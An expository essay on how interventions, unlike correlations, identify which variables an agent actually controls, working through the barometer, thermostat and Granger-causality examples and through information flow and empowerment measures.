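# Intervention versus correlation in identifying an agent's causal handles on its environment

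## What a causal handle is, and how seeing differs from setting

An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings for ends of its own. Bacteria, people and companies are common examples, though researchers in artificial life, philosophy and AI disagree about what else counts. An agent needs something to act with, such as a flagellum that can spin either way, a hand or an output channel. These points of contact are easy to find when somebody has already named the parts, but much harder to find in raw records.

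Suppose a simulated world has produced a table with a column for each variable and a row for each moment, but nobody kept the column names. Some columns may record the movements of creatures, others the weather. The problem is to work out which columns record actions. Zarncke starts from this problem in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* and points out that a label such as "player1_position" would already solve part of it, because whoever wrote the label had decided that there was a player and that this variable belonged to it.

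A *causal handle* is a variable that a system sets from its own internal state and that would change something outside the system if set differently. A data column that looks like a causal handle but hasn't been tested is a *candidate action variable*. Philosophers have long used the handle metaphor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories in which causes in general are handles for manipulating their effects.

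### Effect, source and use

Three questions about a candidate action variable are easy to confuse: whether it changes anything in the surroundings (*effect*), whether the system itself sets it (*source*), and whether the system sets it the way it does because of that effect (*use*). A handle must have effect and source. It doesn't need use, though most people would also require use before calling the system an agent.

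MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency with causal models, give the example of Mr Jones, who can turn on a garden sprinkler or leave it off. The sprinkler makes the grass greener, so it has an effect. Jones decides when it runs, so he is the source of that effect. He waters because watering greens the grass, and he would probably water less if someone sowed a variety that needed less water. If a timer controlled the sprinkler instead, the effect on the grass would be just as large, but Jones would no longer be its source. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) warns that measurements of agency can confuse these two cases, because an outside schedule can be mistaken for choice if the analyst enters it in the model as an action.

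Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, built the same contrast into an experiment. A small neural network learned to predict a four-channel signal while also influencing it. The network computed an action from its internal state, and the simulation added twice the action's value to the first channel. In the control version, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles earlier ones) and affected the channel in the same way. The two versions differed only in the source of the added signal, and could not be told apart by those three statistics of it.

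Each question requires a different change. Testing effect means changing the variable and watching the surroundings. Testing source means changing the system's internal state while keeping the surroundings the same, and watching the variable. Testing use is less direct, because it means changing what the variable does to the world, giving the system a chance to adjust, and seeing whether its behaviour shifts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents in roughly this way. All three tests concern what would happen under a change, which a table of past observations does not directly contain.

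### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The standard tool for reasoning about such changes is the structural causal model. It is a list of equations, one for each variable:

$$X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$$

Here $Pa_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes within the model (its "parents") and $U_i$ for everything the model leaves out. The equation describes a mechanism in which the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. People usually draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the model is causal because it assumes one could interfere with any single mechanism without disturbing the others.

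An *intervention*, written do(A = a), uses that assumption. It replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, Weinberger describes this as breaking all of the arrows into A and only those, so the arrows out of A remain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation in 1993 as Set(X = x) and later changed it to do(X = x).

The *observational distribution* describes how often values occur together when one only watches the system, and it gives P(E | A = a) for an outcome E. The *interventional distribution* describes how often outcomes occur when one sets a variable from outside, and it gives P(E | do(A = a)). According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), any formalism that separates intervention from passive observation counts as a causal framework, whatever its notation.

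When do the two probabilities differ? The usual culprit is a *hidden common cause*, an unrecorded variable that affects both A and E and so makes them vary together. Let u range over the common causes of A and E, and suppose E does not itself influence A. Then

$$P(E \mid A=a) = \sum_u P(E \mid a,u)\,P(u \mid a)$$

$$P(E \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_u P(E \mid a,u)\,P(u)$$

The lines differ only in the last factor. Someone who sees A = a learns something about u, which the first line takes into account, while someone who sets A = a learns nothing about u. If a coin toss decides A, then u and A are unrelated and the lines agree. The lines can also differ when the influence runs from E to A. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but opening one doesn't cause rain.

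### The barometer

The textbook case is a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, but the needle doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on one day in five, storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and the barometer reads "low" on 95% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should estimate the chance of a storm at about 59%, and someone who sees a high reading should estimate it at about 6%. But someone who has just pushed the needle to "low" or "high" should estimate it at 18%, the overall rate. In symbols, P(storm | do(reading)) = P(storm) for either reading.

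*Mutual information* measures this kind of association in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

$$I(A;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid A)$$

with H for uncertainty. In the example, watching the barometer yields about 0.21 bits about the storm. Let a coin set the needle and the figure falls to zero. The quantity has no direction either, since the storm carries just as much information about the reading as the reading does about the storm. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, make both complaints: mutual information is symmetric, and a shared input is enough to produce it.

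More data would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a pair of models that agree on every correlation among their recorded variables. To bring them closer to the problem of agents, read X as what a system senses, Y as a candidate action and Z as something outside. In the first model

$$Y = aX + U, \qquad Z = bX + cY + V$$

and in the second, Y has the same equation but

$$Z = dX + W, \quad \text{with } d = b + ac \text{ and } W = cU + V$$

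Substituting the equation for Y into the first model's equation for Z gives the second model's, so both models produce the same values. But if an experimenter raises Y by one unit, Z changes by c in the first model and doesn't change in the second, so Y is a causal handle on Z only in the first. In the second model, W contains U, the noise that drives Y, which makes U a hidden common cause of Y and Z. U accounts for the part of their correlation that the arrow from Y to Z produces in the first model. An analyst who assumes that Y and Z share no such noise can rule out the second model by observation alone, but the assumption can't come from the correlations.

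Measuring information with interventions fixes this problem but does not show how the system uses the information. LuValle and colleagues demonstrate this with a controller that senses a random bit, passes it along an internal channel and acts to make an external response match the original bit. The sensor errs 10% of the time, the internal channel 5% and the actuator 10%. A second controller is the same except that it inverts its action. Each link carries the same information in both controllers (0.53 bits through the sensor, 0.71 through the internal channel and 0.53 through the actuator), yet the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. The second would do well if the task were to make the response the opposite of the original bit. The amount of information therefore does not show which task, if either, the system is working at.

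### What makes an intervention clean

A variable that an agent sets freely can predict an outcome without causing it. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases where the agent's freedom is not enough. In one, an experimenter looks up the true air pressure and freely sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial still predicts storms but doesn't cause them. In the other, an experimenter gives patients an inactive drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect of being treated.

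The philosopher James Woodward's conditions close these gaps. For an intervention on X to reveal whether X affects Y, it must take complete control of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, as the placebo does. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either, and the experimenter who peeks at the pressure violates this condition. Finally, the intervention must leave Y's other causes as they were. An experimenter who tests a robot's arm by shoving the whole robot violates the second condition, because the shove can move the furniture without the arm.

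These conditions are themselves causal, so they cannot be used to define causation from scratch. They are not viciously circular, however, because applying them requires knowing how the intervention relates to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X affects Y.

Real manipulations seldom change only one variable. A reader of Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2000), described a procedure for giving infants injections that also lowered the air pressure around them and the oxygen in their blood, and asked how do(x) would separate the injection from these other changes. The reply was that do(x) stands for an ideal experiment that manipulates only X. Hernan and Taubman raised a related objection, arguing that "setting" obesity has no definite effect on mortality, since diet and exercise would give different death rates. Pearl later answered that the notation refers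 to a hypothetical minimal intervention and does not depend on the method. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it is less useful to an experimenter, who still has to choose diet or exercise.

It is also unclear in what sense an agent's actions can be treated as freely set, since they too have causes, in the agent's internal state and before that in its surroundings. *Causality in the human niche* takes the pragmatic view that a limited agent in a deterministic but chaotic world can benefit from modelling its actions as if they were autonomous, even if the initial conditions fixed them long ago. This is even less of a problem for an outside observer, who can override the system's control of a variable to test what the variable affects, or leave that control in place and change its causes to test where the variable's value comes from.

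### Can correlation show that a system is the source?

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the best-known account of what an agent must be. It sets three conditions, all of which a system must meet. *Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interaction with its environment. *Normativity* means that it regulates this interaction by its own norms, and can succeed or fail by them. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors fail the normativity condition because no norm regulates them. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the interaction fails the asymmetry condition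 because the mother is its source.

Asymmetry is another name for the source question. Normativity is similar to use but stricter. Mr Jones's watering counts as use regardless of where his taste for green grass came from. For normativity, Barandiaran and colleagues require the norm to arise within the system, or at least to be one the system has made its own. They reject a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside as a model of agency.

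They first consider using energy to establish asymmetry, since the source of an interaction might be whichever side powers it. A gliding bird is a counterexample, because the wind does nearly all the work while the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. They then consider measuring whether changes inside the system precede and predict changes in the environment. They grant that such statistical measures can pick out clear instances of agency, but doubt them as a general criterion, partly because the methods typically assume stable statistics and only weak non-linearity, assumptions that many real systems violate. Their other reason is that the measures would probably miss the difference between a person who falls off a cliff and one who dives from it into the sea, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents apart from a split second at the edge.

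They add, in parentheses, an important exception for a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives. It matters because the problem they describe is a faint signal, which enough data can overcome. The barometer's problem is worse, because its correlation is strong and would stay strong in a sample of any size, so more data would not help.

Their own solution is to give up on causation for something they consider weaker, which they call modulation. The state of the agent S and the state of the environment E each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. What breaks the symmetry is that for some stretch of time T the agent also changes one of those conditions, p:

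$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \qquad p \in Q$$

The diver's muscles, for instance, turn "standing on rock" into "falling freely". This is a good description, but it seems to rely on causation. Saying that the change in p depends on S means that a different S would have produced a different p, which is a claim about an intervention. Reading it this way makes the cliff case less difficult. If we set the muscles to stand still just before the descent, the diver stays on the ledge, but someone whose ledge has crumbled still falls. This reading also handles the bird, which would end up somewhere else if we held its wings at another angle in the same wind, regardless of what supplied the energy.

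Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of modulation is incomplete, and that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a changed condition or an ordinary variable. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later brought causation back into the theory, arguing that self-maintaining systems ground a form of causality characteristic of agents.

### Where the system ends

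Asking whether a system sets a variable from its own internal state requires first deciding what is internal. A common statistical tool for this is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of the system statistically independent of the outside. Work on agents usually divides the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards.

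Some researchers doubt that data alone can determine the boundary. LuValle and colleagues treat it as part of the experimental set-up, which the observer specifies. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something counts as the source of its own movement in a formal model depends on which causal variables the modeller has included, and that this choice is arbitrary. This holds even where intuition is clear, as with a bird flapping its wings, which seems to be the source of its own movement, and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, which does not. MacDermott and colleagues accept a mild version of this view. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk round the garden.

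"Arbitrary" seems too strong. Once the variables are chosen, whether setting one of them changes another is a matter of fact, and an experimenter can be wrong about it. The dependence on a frame is still real, though, and it affects the unlabelled table of numbers. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition of agency that one could apply "almost automatically" to variables that carry no hint of what they represent. Removing the column names does not quite achieve this, because somebody still chose which columns to record.

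## How correlation picks out the wrong variables

Correlation can suggest a causal handle where there is none, as in the barometer example, but it can also miss a real one. Missing real handles may be the more serious problem when looking for agents, because agents are often good at keeping variables steady, and a variable that barely changes has little variation to correlate with the agent's actions.

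### A clock mistaken for a choice

Tsiokos uses a very small example, the "schedule trap", to illustrate the danger of mistaking an outside schedule for choice. An outside clock produces a bit that determines the next state of the environment, and the agent's actions have no effect. Tsiokos scores the agent by its empowerment, the largest amount of information it could send into its later environment by choosing its actions.

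In the correct model, the clock's bit is part of the state of the world. If the bit is 1, the surroundings end up in the same state whichever action the agent takes, so the agent has 0 bits of control. In the wrong model, the analyst drops the clock from the state and enters its bit as the agent's action. "Action" 0 then leads to one state and "action" 1 to the other. The agent therefore appears to have 1 bit of control, the most that a choice between two options can give.

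An analyst working from a table without column names could easily mistake the clock for one of the agent's actions. The clock's column predicts the next state perfectly and the agent's real actions don't predict it at all, so ranking the columns by mutual information with the next state would put the clock at the top. Setting the clock by hand would not expose the error, because the clock does affect the next state and is the wrong variable only because the agent doesn't control it. Observing the agent's internal state without intervening on it could also mislead the analyst, since the internal state of an agent that senses the clock will match the clock.

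Tsiokos also checked a system with only one action. Its state changes from step to step, but its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps, because it could not have done anything else. A search based only on movement would have counted it as an agent.

### A thermostat that seems to do nothing

For the opposite error, take a heated room. Its temperature is

$$T = 20 + H - L$$

where H is the warming from the heater and L is the loss of heat to the outside, both in degrees. On half of all days L is 2 and on the other half it is 6. A perfect thermostat sets H equal to L. The table gives the temperature with the thermostat working, and then with somebody overriding it and fixing the heater by hand.

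| | Mild day (L = 2) | Cold day (L = 6) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat working (H = L) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| do(H = 2) | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| do(H = 6) | 24 | 20 | 22 |

In records of the working thermostat, the room temperature (T) never changes, so it shares 0 bits of information with the heater setting (H). H matches the heat loss (L) perfectly, so they share 1 bit. An analyst who trusted these figures would conclude that the heater is unrelated to the room's temperature and closely related to the weather. If a coin decides H each day instead, the ranking reverses, with H and T sharing half a bit and H and L sharing none.

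Economists met this problem when studying central banks. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) compared American prices before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and prices since then to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The Federal Reserve had learned to adjust the money supply to offset changes in velocity, which is roughly how often each dollar changes hands. It held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, then let money grow by 7.5% a year when velocity fell. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable.

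Friedman meant this as praise, but it could mislead anyone working from the records. Money growth more than doubled with little change in inflation, so money would appear to have little influence on prices, the opposite of what Friedman believed. This problem had been raised long before, and it seems to have been raised first against Friedman. *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972) reports that the economists Kareken and Solow had objected in 1963 that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show no correlation with the level of economic activity.

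Perfect control is an idealisation, and one might hope that a realistic controller would leave more evidence. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, tested this by simulation. The controller has an output O and senses a quantity P, which it tries to hold at a target value R. A disturbance D also pushes on P:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

Kennaway fixed R at 0 and let D wander smoothly, changing substantially over about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

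| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | None, only a path through P | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations smaller than about 0.05 as noise, so both pairs with a direct link appear unrelated, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated. Delaying the output's effect on P made little difference, provided the delay was short enough for the controller to remain stable. Comparing O with later values of P also made little difference.

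This happens because P is the sum of what the controller does and what the world does, and the controller acts to make the two cancel. The variation left in P is what the controller failed to cancel, so a better controller leaves less of it. For this particular controller, when R is 0, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. The average product of O and its rate of change equals the total change in O²/2 divided by the length of the run. If O stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and so does the correlation between O and P.

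Small gaps in the records make correlations even less reliable. If an analyst measures all of D and adds it to O, the sum equals P exactly. When Kennaway hid a part of D that made up a tenth of its variance, the correlation between P and the sum of O and the rest of D fell from 1 to 0.132. This happened because the hidden part, though small compared with D, was several times larger than the variation left in P.

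Many methods for working out causes from records assume *faithfulness*, which means that a causal connection always leaves some correlation behind. The usual defence of this assumption is that a connection could go unseen only if several influences happened to cancel exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. That argument is reasonable for a random collection of mechanisms but weak for a thermostat or a warm-blooded animal, where engineering or evolution has produced the cancellation. Real controllers do make errors, and *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) uses these errors to recover a thermostat's effect from records, but only if the outside temperature was recorded too.

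The handle is easier to detect by correlation when the goal moves. In another run, Kennaway let the target R vary at random, independently of D, as if somebody kept turning the thermostat's dial. The correlation between the output and the sensed quantity rose to 0.718. An agent that is always moving things to new places should therefore be easier to detect by correlation than one that keeps things where they are. But the correlation between the output and the error R − P was −0.002, so correlation still missed the only variable that directly drives the output.

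Kennaway also describes a way to use this odd pattern, called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some variable. If the variable hardly changes, a controller may be holding it steady, and the experimenter then looks for whatever changed to oppose the disturbance. In the heated room, the experimenter sets L instead of just observing it. Raising L from 2 to 6 leaves T at 20 while H rises from 2 to 6, which points to the heater.

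### Does it help to know what came first?

Causes come before their effects, so the order of events might seem to settle which variable is the handle. Peston's model shows why it needn't. In a simplified form,

$$Z_{t+1} = aZ_t + U_t + e_{t+1}$$

where Z is a target such as national income (measured from its average), U is an instrument such as government spending, and e is a random shock. The government sees Z before choosing U. Its best policy is U = −aZ, which cancels everything predictable and leaves only the new shock. Spending is then perfectly correlated with this year's income, which it can no longer change, and uncorrelated with next year's income, which it does change.

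The sign of the correlation doesn't help either when policy is imperfect. Suppose a is 0.5. The correlation between spending and next year's income is −0.2 if the government corrects too little, with U = −0.3Z, and +0.2 if it corrects too much, with U = −0.7Z. In both cases, an extra unit of spending raises next year's income by one unit.

Two popular statistics use time more carefully. *Granger causality*, which comes from econometrics, compares two predictions of a variable X. One uses only X's own past and the other adds the past of Y. If the second is better, Y "Granger-causes" X. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the standard measure as

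$$F_{Y \to X} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

where ε is the prediction error without Y and ε′ the error with it. *Transfer entropy* applies the same idea to information:

$$T_{Y \to X} = H(X_{t+1} \mid X_{\text{past}}) - H(X_{t+1} \mid X_{\text{past}}, Y_{\text{past}})$$

For variables with a joint normal distribution, Granger causality (F) and transfer entropy (T) are equivalent, and F is twice T when T is measured in nats.

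Unlike mutual information, both statistics are directional, and they sometimes find a handle that mutual information misses. For example, a button might open a shut window and shut an open one. If people press it at random, half the time, knowing only whether it was pressed doesn't help predict whether the window will be open afterwards, so the mutual information is zero. But the press and the window's current position together determine its next position, so the transfer entropy is one bit.

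Both statistics still fail to detect the effect of the government's spending. The history of income fully determines spending, so adding spending to that history improves no prediction. Both statistics are therefore zero, whether or not the policy is the best one. The same happens with any controller that follows a fixed rule based on the recorded past of whatever it controls.

Hidden common causes defeat them in the other direction. The barometer's needle moves some hours before the storm arrives, so it helps to predict storms even for someone who knows about all the earlier ones, and it passes the Granger test. *Causality Networks* (2014) reduces the problem to two recorded variables and one hidden signal, a:

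$$X_t = a_{t-1} + b_t, \qquad Y_t = a_{t-2} + c_t$$

The signal reaches X after one step and Y after two, and b and c are independent noise. If a, b and c are normally distributed, each with variance 1 and no memory of earlier values, then Y's own past does not help predict Y, and the prediction error has variance 2. Adding the previous value of X as a predictor reduces this variance to 1.5. That makes F about 0.29, which corresponds to about 0.21 bits of transfer entropy from X to Y, and there is none from Y to X. A one-way influence of X on Y could produce the same figures, but here setting X would not change Y.

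Including the hidden signal in both predictions would remove the illusion of influence, but only if the signal has been recorded. *Causality Networks* cites an argument that hidden common causes in physical systems are more likely to produce an apparent influence in both directions, so that pattern could be a warning sign. This is little help in studying agents, because an agent that senses its surroundings and acts on them has real influence running both ways. Even if X really does drive Y, it may still be impossible to tell whether something hidden drives them both. *Unified Causality Analysis Based on the Degrees of Freedom* (2024), which proposes another method for records of this kind, expresses the belief that nobody could detect such a hidden driver without extra knowledge of the systems.

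A system whose causes are known for certain can show how far prediction and causation differ. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell updates at every step by a fixed rule, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so a cell two places away cannot affect it within one step. Yet the map of transfer entropy from cells two places away looked fairly similar to the map for immediate neighbours, because nearby cells have correlated states.

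They found the opposite error in the same automaton. Large regions repeat a pattern every four steps, so each cell's own past predicts its next state almost perfectly. Transfer entropy from its neighbours is therefore close to zero, even though changing a neighbour would have changed that state. Averaged over the automaton, transfer entropy between neighbours was 0.080 bits, compared with 0.523 bits for a measure based on interventions.

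Lizier and Prokopenko raised the transfer entropy to 0.521 bits, almost the same figure, by accounting for the cell's other neighbour and shortening the history to a single step. But this required knowing which cells were causes, which is what someone searching for handles is trying to find out. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest building up the list one cause at a time, but leave testing this to later work.

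*Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) reports that transfer entropy is also often misleading in small networks of oscillators, partly because it can make an indirect connection look direct. This is a serious fault when mapping a network's direct connections, but it matters less when looking for causal handles, because a handle can work indirectly, as when someone moves a stone with a stick.

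Researchers have also used predictive measures to identify the source of a behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth described one such measure, *G-autonomy*, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). It is the extent to which a variable's own past helps to predict its future, compared with predictions from the past of external variables. The measure is attractive because a system that runs itself should be easier to predict from its own history. In simulations of predation, evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy.

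Seth's measure of autonomy depends on which external variables the analyst has recorded. A toy boat drifting in a slow, unrecorded current scores as highly autonomous because its past speed predicts its next speed very well, even though the current is moving it. The measure can also score an agent too low. An animal that escapes a predator by dodging left or right at random is the source of every dodge, but it scores zero on this variable because its earlier dodges don't help predict the next one. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, makes the general criticism that Granger causality is not a strict causal measure and depends on the regression method. Seth's measure may describe self-predictability well, but that is a different property from being the source of the behavior.

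### A formula for effect

Some recent definitions of agency still rely on prediction to establish effect. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose three conditions, where S is the state before an action A, and S′ is the state after it:

- *Choice*: H(A | S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action.
- *Effect*: MI(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action carries information about the next state beyond what the present state provides. (MI is mutual information.)
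- *Predictive asymmetry*: H(S′ | S, A) and H(S, A | S′) differ, so predicting forwards is harder or easier than working backwards.

They call the quantity in the effect condition the agent's "active causal contribution". When conditioned on the present state, this quantity is close to a transfer entropy with a short memory, and the same doubts apply to it.

Hafez and colleagues observed actions rather than setting them. In the main experiment, trained policies controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the researchers logged the states and the actions that the policies chose. Some runs added random noise of 1% to 4% to the actions, which comes close to an intervention, but the noise was meant to imitate a fault and test whether a monitor would detect it. A second experiment logged conversations between language models, treating one model's reply as the action and the other's next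 message as the new state. To show that the robot meets the effect condition, the researchers simply state that actions influence outcomes. This is true of a simulated robot's motors, but we know it from how the simulator works, not from the logged data.

All three conditions can hold even when the action has no causal effect. Suppose that each minute a postman comes to the gate with probability 1/2. When he comes, the dog hears him and barks, and then a letter drops through the door. The data include S (whether a letter came in the previous minute), A (whether the dog barks) and S′ (whether a letter comes next), but not whether the postman came to the gate.

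Barking is unrelated to whether a letter came the minute before, so H(A | S) is 1 bit and the dog has "choice". Barking predicts the next letter perfectly, so MI(A; S′ | S) is also 1 bit, the largest value possible here. The asymmetry condition is satisfied too, because no uncertainty remains looking forwards, while 1 bit remains looking backwards: a letter lets us infer the bark, but not whether a letter came the minute before. Yet if the dog were kept quiet, letters would still come every other minute on average.

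The paper's main measure, *bi-predictability*, doesn't help either. It divides the information that S and A together carry about S′ by the total uncertainty in all three. For the dog it is one third, and the trained robots averaged 0.33. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a bystander can get a value typical of a working agent. The perfect thermostat fails the effect condition altogether, because no variable can carry information about a temperature that never changes.

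These objections are less serious for the paper's practical proposal, which is to monitor such statistics for signs that an agent's interaction with its environment has gone wrong. This requires a statistic that shifts when something breaks, and a correlation can shift in this way. On the simulated robot, the monitor detected about 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for one that tracked only the reward.

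The effect condition is also sound if S includes every common cause of A and S′ and the action still varies at random once S is known. Watching the action and setting it then give the same probabilities for S′, so a positive value means a real effect. A simulated robot whose policy draws on its own random numbers could come close to meeting these conditions. However, Hafez and colleagues sorted each variable into just three bins to make the calculation manageable. The policy responds to the exact angles and speeds of the joints, which also determine how the body will move next, so the detail lost within a bin can act as a hidden common cause. If somebody unplugged the motors in mid-stride, the policy's commands would no longer affect the robot's movements but could go on predicting them until the robot came to rest.

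## Measuring how much an action can change the surroundings

A measure of effect should be zero for the commands of an unplugged robot, however well they predict its movements. One way to achieve this is to still use mutual information, but measure it on data where something unrelated to the system chooses the actions.

### Information flow

To find out where a river's water goes, one can pour in a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and look for it downstream. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, begin with this method and consider an equivalent for information, which would be to inject random noise into one part of a system and see which other parts later carry information about it. The analogy is imperfect. Amounts of water add up, so a little dye reveals the undisturbed current, but amounts of information don't add up in this way. They therefore define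 their measure, *information flow*, with the do-operator:

$$I(A \to E) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_e p(e \mid do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(e \mid do(a'))}$$

Here p(a) is how often A takes the value a when nobody interferes. One sets A to each of its values, finds the resulting distribution of outcomes, and averages these distributions, weighting each by p(a). The information flow is the average gap, in bits, between the separate distributions and their average. It is zero if the outcomes have the same distribution whatever value A is set to. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that the formula becomes ordinary mutual information if one removes the interventions.

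Measuring information flow avoids the errors that come from using correlation in the barometer and heated-room examples. The flow is zero from the needle to the storm and 0.5 bits from the heater to the temperature.

One can also fix other variables by intervention while measuring the flow. Ay and Polani illustrate this with two variables, X and Y, that start at 0 and 1 in either order and swap values at every step. Each variable could be copying the other, or each could be inverting its own value independently. The records would be identical, and transfer entropy is zero in both cases because X's past already determines its future. But if an experimenter fixes X at the start and then sets Y, the next value of X follows Y only if the variables copy each other. The information flow from Y to X at that step is one bit in the copying system and zero in the inverting one.

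Lizier and Prokopenko explain that isolating a direct effect requires fixing enough of the outcome's other causes to block every indirect route. A causal handle can work through indirect routes, but fixing variables is still useful because averages can hide a real effect even when an intervention has removed the influence of hidden common causes. For the button that opens a shut window and shuts an open one, information flow is zero, as mutual information was, but also fixing the window's present position raises the flow to one bit.

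LuValle and colleagues describe a version of this problem that cannot be fixed this way. If random noise arrives after the action and combines with it as the window's position combines with the button, the action changes the outcome every time, yet the outcome carries no information about the action. Similarly, turning over a tossed coin before anyone looks at it always changes which side is up, but heads and tails remain equally likely.

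The weights p(a) can also hide an effect. Suppose an experimenter fixes the heat loss at 2 and leaves the thermostat running. The thermostat then always sets the heater to 2, so that setting gets all the weight and the flow is zero, even though a setting of 6 would make the room four degrees warmer. Ay and Polani state that zero flow rules out an effect as long as every state of the fixed variables sometimes occurs. This condition seems too weak, because the action must also vary once those variables are fixed, and here it does not.

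*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions more generally how well the result of an intervention describes the flow of information in the undisturbed system, since intervening disturbs the system. The measure also doesn't follow a chain rule, so a total flow may not split neatly into parts. These objections are reasonable if the goal is to learn how a brain or a cell processes information when left alone. They matter less in a search for causal handles, because whether a variable is a handle depends on what would happen if it were set differently.

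### Empowerment

If the system's own habits can give useless weights, one solution is to choose the weights that make the information as large as possible. This is how empowerment works. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose goal for artificial agents, and defined it as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where A is an action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. The formula comes from communications engineering, where it gives the *capacity* of a channel, meaning the most information that a sender can get through a noisy line by choosing how often to send each signal. In this case the actions are the signals, the later state is what arrives, and the world in between is the line. Unlike mutual information, capacity has a direction, because the calculation assumes complete control over the input.

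The heated room makes a simple example. Suppose we choose each of the heater's two settings, 2 and 6, half the time, and then try to work out the setting from the temperature without knowing the heat loss:

| Temperature | How often | What it reveals about the heater |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | The setting was 2 |
| 20 | 1/2 | Nothing |
| 24 | 1/4 | The setting was 6 |

Half the time we can infer the setting (one bit) from the temperature, and the rest of the time we learn nothing about it, which gives an average of 0.5 bits. No other choice of weights gives more, so the capacity is 0.5 bits. If we also know the heat loss, we can always infer the setting from the temperature, and the capacity is one bit.

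The result depends on which actions are available. If the heater had a third setting of 10, the capacity would rise to one bit even if the heat loss were unknown, because the settings 2 and 10 never produce the same temperature. If the thermostat jammed at 2, it would have only one action and no empowerment, although an experimenter who overrode it and set the heater by hand would still find 0.5 bits. The single-action system that Tsiokos checked also scored zero, because a channel with only one possible signal can't carry a message. The formula doesn't determine which actions the system itself can take, so someone has to establish that before calculating its empowerment. This is why the schedule trap could produce a whole bit of false control.

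In a world without randomness, the starting state and the actions determine the outcome, so the information is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, a result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates from earlier work. For noisy worlds, standard algorithms improve the weights step by step.

A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculates an agent's empowerment on an infinite square grid. The agent can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells, and it senses its own position. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) for one step and log₂ 61 (about 5.93 bits) for five. Klyubin and colleagues then added a fixed box, which blocks some routes and slightly lowers five-step empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits.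 If the agent can push the box and also senses its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's.

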